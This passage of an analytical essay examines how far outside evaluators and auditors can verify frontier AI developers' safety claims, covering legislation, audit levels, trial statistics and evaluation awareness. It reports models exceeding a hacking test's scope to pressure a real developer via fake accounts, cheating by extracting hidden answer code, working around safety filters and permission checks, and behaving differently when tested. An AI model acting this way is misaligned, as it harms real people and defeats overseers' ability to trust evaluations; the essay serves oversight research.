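| New York's RAISE Act | No | Main duties due in January 2027 |
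| US executive order on frontier models | No | Voluntary framework finalised in August |
| White House accord | It has promised to hire an auditor of its controls | Auditors due by 31 December |

A federal law could go further than state laws or override them. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying an advanced model. Congress has not passed it. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse over AI and reports that it has previously tried to block state AI rules.

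Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

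Whether evaluators need a licence and whether the government must prove its case in court would both affect access. Without a licence requirement, a new evaluator could start work quickly, but so could a firm with no relevant skill that a developer had picked because it was unlikely to cause trouble. A court would want strong evidence, and an evaluator with a week of API access will rarely be able to show that a catastrophe is imminent. The government could therefore need much deeper access to make its case than current evaluators usually get.

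### Proposals for stronger access

Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a common scale for audits, with four AI Assurance Levels, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive them. At the levels in between, auditors get progressively deeper access and rely less on the company's word.

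Assurance levels resemble the access levels in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, but they describe how much confidence an audit should give rather than what an evaluator can do with a model. An evaluator could have the weights, the gradients and a month to use them, and still be wrong about the company if staff were secretly using a more capable model. An auditor at a high assurance level would have to rule out that possibility.

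The accord gives companies a reason to adopt a scale like this soon. Six of them should have external auditors by January, and each could then call itself audited, whether its auditor spent two days reading policies or three months inside the company. Stating the level would let readers tell the difference.

The main objection is that nobody can yet deliver the higher audit levels, which require tools for verifying what a company runs on its computers and more auditors with rare technical skills than currently exist. Meanwhile, a company might pass an audit at the lowest level and advertise it, giving customers more confidence than the audit justifies. Brundage and colleagues can reply that people can at least recognise a low grade on a public scale, whereas they can't tell from a phrase such as "external testing" how rigorous the testing was, but this reply works only if companies have to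 publish the grade.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes protections for researchers who test models without a developer's invitation. Anyone can test a released product, but many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get past its safeguards. A researcher who tries may lose their account or, at worst, be sued. The paper asks developers to promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and responsibly report the flaws they find. It also asks for protection against account suspension, which would matter more day to day because a researcher without an account can't finish the work.

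Companies object that an attacker could claim to be doing research. If a developer has to leave an account open while its user asks for help with a nerve agent, the protection could become dangerous. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that an independent process could review suspensions afterwards. Vetting would keep out most impostors but bring back some of the selection the proposal is meant to avoid. A sensible compromise would be to protect most research without prior approval and require vetting only for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological and chemical weapons.

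Researchers protected by a safe harbour could rerun an invited evaluator's tests on the released product, and if the results differed, the developer would have to explain why. The safe harbour would not give them access before launch, a helpful-only model or the raw reasoning traces.

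## Which safety claims outsiders can verify

A developer releasing a model may make at least five claims about its safety: that it achieved a certain test score, that a capability is below a dangerous level, that safeguards stop misuse, that the model has no harmful aims, and that the company followed its own procedures. "Externally tested" could refer to any of these, and an evaluator with enough access to check one may be unable to check the others.

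| Claim | What an outsider needs | How far current access supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| A reported score is correct | The same version, tasks, tools and scoring rules, and enough queries to repeat the test | Well for public benchmarks once the model is on sale, badly for the developer's private tests |
| A capability is below a threshold | A precise threshold, a version with few refusals, and time for strong elicitation | Partly. Some evaluators get the right versions, but usually for two weeks or less, and some thresholds are vague |
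| Safeguards resist misuse | The filters used in the product, permission to attack them, and access again after each fix | Fairly well in some government tests, though developers may change the filters afterwards |
| The model has no harmful aims | Realistic scenarios, several checkpoints, raw reasoning, activations and facts about training | Badly. Evaluators mostly watch behaviour, and models often recognise the tests |
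| The company followed its procedures | Written rules, internal records and private interviews with staff | Badly, though METR has worked inside Anthropic, and six companies have promised to hire auditors |

### Scores

Anyone with an account can rerun a public benchmark on a released model. Kinniment and colleagues used public models for METR's November update, so they did not need a developer's invitation. But if an outsider gets a different score, the developer's score is not necessarily wrong, because the outsider and the developer may have used different scaffolds, token limits or scoring rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule alone changed METR's estimate more than twentyfold.

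Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check what the company reported on its launch page for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic compared the new model with its own previous one, so it supplied both sets of figures. Maier also worries that a seller can adjust the quality of a hosted model with a setting that buyers can't see. A customer who gets a lower score can't tell whether the original figure was wrong or the product has changed.

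Maier doesn't accuse Anthropic of dishonesty. Maier's complaint is fair for internal tests, which make up much of a system card, but too strong for public benchmarks, where a false score would be risky if thousands of customers could try to reproduce it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran most evaluations in-house and generally took rival models' scores from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards. A comparison table in a card may therefore combine unchecked figures from several companies.

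### Thresholds

An outsider has to know where a threshold is to check that a model is below it. This can be hard, as with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards.

Anthropic uses two levels to rate a model's chemical and biological danger. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

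*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the system card's evidence for this decision. Participants used the model in demanding research exercises, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 16 people who did that exercise, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found pervasive failures of judgment in the model's work.

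Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, an evaluator who repeated the exercise and got identical results still wouldn't know whether the model had passed. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than its judgments on previous models, and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

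Even a numerical threshold doesn't always let outsiders verify a safety claim. In September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of its research due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. A few days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for this risk, a decision Mowshowitz disputes. If the threshold is still a doubling, METR's estimate can't show that Anthropic is below it, because the true figure could be as high as 3.

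Developers may also discount a bad result. When Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, the model scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Those reasons are sensible, but a low score against simulated targets would also have been weak evidence about real people, and a company has less reason to look for faults in a reassuring result.

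### Safeguards, aims and procedures

An outsider can disprove a claim about safeguards with one successful attack. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5, and finding one would show that the safeguards had a serious weakness. Supporting the claim takes much longer, because skilled people have to repeatedly try and fail to break the safeguards.

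Outside evaluators also have to attack the version of a model that customers will use. In tests without that version's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model Anthropic compared. If the customer version still stops such requests, more of the protection comes from the safeguards, which evaluators can't test if they only have the model without them.

The claim that a model has no harmful aims is the hardest to verify. A model may behave differently when it recognizes an evaluation, and no existing test directly measures a model's aims, so even full access would leave some doubt.

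It is easier in principle to check whether a company followed its procedures, since auditors in other industries routinely make similar checks. Outsiders can see some of the evidence, such as whether a system card appeared on launch day, but not the important parts. For example, Anthropic says that external evaluators' input contributes to its risk judgments and launch decisions. To find out whether a finding had ever delayed a release, an outsider would need the records of those decisions and would have to ask staff whether the records were complete.

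### From a clean test to a safety claim

Suppose an evaluator finds nothing alarming, and the developer cites this as evidence that a model is below a danger threshold. The argument needs five premises:

1. **The tested version was relevantly the same as the released one.** Otherwise the result describes a different model, and the developer has to show that the changes were too small to matter, as in the earlier example of a checkpoint that gained 6 points before release.
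2. **Elicitation was adequate.** Otherwise the score is only a minimum, and a better scaffold or more attempts might reveal a dangerous ability.
3. **The model behaved as it would in use.** Otherwise the evaluator has learned how the model acts when someone is testing it.
4. **The evaluator could report freely.** Otherwise readers can't be sure that they would have heard about a bad result.
5. **The results bear on the claim.** Otherwise the evaluator may be right about everything it measured while the claim remains untested.

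If a premise fails, the claim may still be true, but the test no longer gives much reason to believe it. Small doubts about each premise also add up. If each of the five had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 59%.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good case for examining whether outsiders can verify the claim that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR listed what OpenAI had provided and gave its view on that threshold.

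| Premise | Mark | Evidence from METR |
|---|---|---|
| Same version | Supported | METR tested the final checkpoint |
| Adequate elicitation | Unsupported | METR considered none of its time-horizon estimates robust. Length of access: not stated |
| Same behaviour as in use | Unsupported | The model cheated unusually often and reasoned a good deal about the test environment |
| Free reporting | Unsupported | OpenAI had to approve the text, though METR said its conclusions didn't change |
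| Results bear on the claim | Supported | METR said it did not believe the model met the threshold |

METR's conclusion was probably still right. As is common, the time-horizon test would not have justified the conclusion by itself, but it was one of several pieces of evidence, and the model was not close to the threshold.

The cheating affects two of the premises in different ways. METR reported that in one task the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. A model that cheats to get a high score is presumably not trying to look weak on that task, so the cheating is mild evidence against sandbagging. But METR could not tell how many tasks the model would have solved without cheating. It also thought the prompts in its scaffold could influence how often a model cheats, so the rate might be quite different in OpenAI's products.

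The effect of OpenAI's control over publication is harder to judge. The claim that the approval process made no difference is marked "unsupported" because readers have only METR's word for it. Readers would not have needed to ask whether approval mattered if the contract had let METR publish any conclusion about risk.

The same evaluation would give almost no support to the claim that the model couldn't help make a biological weapon. If OpenAI had cited it as evidence for that claim, the last premise would have failed, however good METR's work was.

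### When "consistent with" is not support

That kind of mismatch is easy to miss in a system card. The executive summary for Opus 5.5 called the external findings "consistent with" Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic had already used the phrase in nearly identical statements about METR's work on Mythos 5 in June and on Mythos 5.1 at the start of September.

The wording is accurate, but a result is consistent with a claim whenever both can be true. It supports the claim only if the evaluator would probably have found something different had the claim been false. Ten business days of testing might easily have produced the same findings for a model somewhat above Anthropic's line, in which case those findings are weak evidence of which side of the line Opus 5.5 is on.

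METR drafted the summary of its work for the card, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. That procedure protects METR from having claims it didn't approve attributed to it, but it doesn't cover Anthropic's one-sentence version in the executive summary.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so an evaluator who finds that Mythos can't do something has good evidence that Fable's users can't get it to do that either. A failure by Fable isn't good evidence about Mythos, because Fable may have failed only because a filter blocked it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported its own results from the final snapshots unless it specified otherwise, but said that external evaluators test different iterations, with or without harmlessness training. Readers therefore have to find out which iteration each evaluator tested.

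### Why it is easier to find a danger

Most of these premises matter much less when the evaluator finds something bad. A UK AI Security Institute test of Claude Mythos 5 shows why. The institute ran the test in July 2026, the month after Anthropic published the model's system card.

The institute was testing the model's hacking ability, with Anthropic's safeguards against hacking switched off. In this capture-the-flag challenge, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos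 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

One such run would have been enough to show that the model could behave this way, but having 43 runs also helped to estimate how often it did. The observed rate is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. At that rate, an evaluator who made only five runs would have had about a 31% chance of not seeing the behavior at all.

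Weak elicitation could not have undermined the finding, since better elicitation would only have revealed more. No one needed access to the model's activations to see that it had contacted a real person. The premise about behaviour in use is more complicated, because the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. Someone could argue that it would have left them alone if it had known they were real.

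Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the evaluation in a simulation. Mythos 5 again frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results with other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

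Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that can convince itself that real people are simulated may also do so outside a test, which makes the excuse itself a safety concern. They also warn that such invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor.

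The same asymmetry applies to capabilities. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model, including an earlier version of Mythos, had completed. A newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three successes proved that an AI model could do it, whereas years of failures by other models could not have proved that none could. Failures are also weaker evidence because, in another of the institute's simulations, the newest models kept making progress well beyond a million tokens, where older ones had levelled off.

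An evaluator can check an alarming result by reading the transcript and rerunning the case, but a clean test leaves no comparable event to investigate. An alarming result can still be wrong, because the model may have cheated, or out of date, because the developer may have fixed the fault before release, as Anthropic said it largely had with Claude Opus 4.

The institute could discover the bad behaviour just by watching the model, but it can't verify in the same way that the developer has fixed it. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. One explanation is better training. The other is greater awareness of being tested, in which case the improvement might disappear in real use.

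### What 300 clean trials leave open

There is a simple way to calculate how much a clean result rules out. Let *p* be the chance that the model fails in any one trial, where failing means doing the dangerous thing. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

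(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 43 | 7% | 70,000 |
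| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The table gives the exact figure for 10 trials because the shortcut's 30% is a little too high. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate. After 300 clean trials the true rate may well be zero, but the trials alone can't distinguish zero from, say, half a percent.

Some of the behaviour developers report is much rarer than that. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very occasionally, launching other agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and each time the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. An external evaluator running 300 trials at that rate would have at most a 3% chance of seeing a single case.

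The evaluator would need 30,000 clean trials to put the upper bound at 0.01%. If each trial took two hours and 20 ran at once, the testing would last 125 days. The developer can observe that many interactions during normal business, and an evaluator could learn more from records of them than from any test it had time to run.

### Why real trials are rarely independent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each trial is a separate random draw from the situations in which the model will be used. Evaluators usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each one several times. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios, each run 10 times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the evaluator has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

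The right figure is normally somewhere in between. A standard rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 10 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones and the upper bound is about 5.5%. Even this bound may be too low, because the same few people probably wrote all 30 scenarios and gave them similar tools and files.

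Random draws are also a poor model of an attacker, who looks for an input that works and then keeps using it. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a filter, the risk is higher than 0.01% once somebody has found that prompt and posted it online. The time skilled attackers spent trying to break a safeguard is usually more informative than the number of prompts it blocked.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect all the trials at once. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator review the transcripts of its automated audit using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43%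 of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

In the worst case, the model behaved well in those transcripts only because it suspected a test. If the same were true of 43% of 300 clean trials, only 171 would be informative, and the upper bound would rise only modestly, from 1% to about 1.8%. If it were true of 95%, only 15 trials would be informative, and the bound would be 18%. The scenarios that look most like tests are quite likely also the ones with the most tempting opportunities for harm, in which case these bounds are too low.

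cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 43% at all, and the model's choices may have been harmless, such as pointing out that the situation looked artificial. But a reader needs to know the effect to make the correction, and an outside evaluator without access to activations can't measure it with the same method.

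### Whether limited tests give false assurance

People who accept all of this still disagree about whether limited outside tests are worth having. Casper and colleagues, who argue against relying on black-box audits, come closest to saying that such tests can do harm. When people see a respected evaluator's name in a system card, they may think the evaluator checked far more than it did. Apollo Research seems to have acted on a similar worry when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

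Mowshowitz notes that each model's results in biology are modestly better than the last one's, so each release looks acceptable. He expects that some model will eventually make a sudden jump, and he isn't convinced that Anthropic's method would catch it in advance. His criticism concerns Anthropic's own trials, but it applies at least as much to an outsider who repeats a shorter version of them.

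*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is a necessary minimum. The UK and US AI Safety Institutes take much the same view in practice. They told readers not to take their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a sign that the model was safe, but they continued testing.

The Mythos 5 incident is the best argument for their position. On 1 September, four weeks after the institute published its account, Anthropic announced that it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking evaluations, presumably including the institute's. So a test meant to measure hacking led a developer to change its published claim about its models' aims. But this happened only after Mythos 5 was in use, and partly because the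 institute had left the internet connected.

METR is the clearest advocate of reviewing a developer's evidence instead of briefly retesting each model. Its October assessment of research at Anthropic shows the benefit, since nobody can learn from an API how much faster a company's staff are working. But Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, so readers can't see all of it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

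Readers of such a review have to trust a few people's judgment of material they can't see. The reviewers have to trust much of what the developer gives them, and an honest company can still mislead them, as Anthropic did with its mistaken first answer about training pressure. Running even a few tests gives reviewers something to compare with the developer's figures.

The case for review is strongest when the evidence exists only inside the company, as with the pace of research, rare incidents in internal use and compliance with procedures. It is much weaker for safeguards, where testing can find flaws that documents might not show. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and a careful reading of OpenAI's design documents might never have revealed it. To assess whether a model has harmful aims, an evaluator would want both review and testing, and would still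 be unsure.

The worry about false assurance is mostly justified for clean results but not for alarming ones, so ending limited tests would sacrifice their ability to reveal problems. A simpler remedy would be for developers to say which claim each outside test bears on and to repeat the evaluator's main caveat wherever they cite the result. Anthropic could have done this for Opus 5.5 by adding a sentence to the executive summary saying that METR had not tried to verify the company's thresholds.
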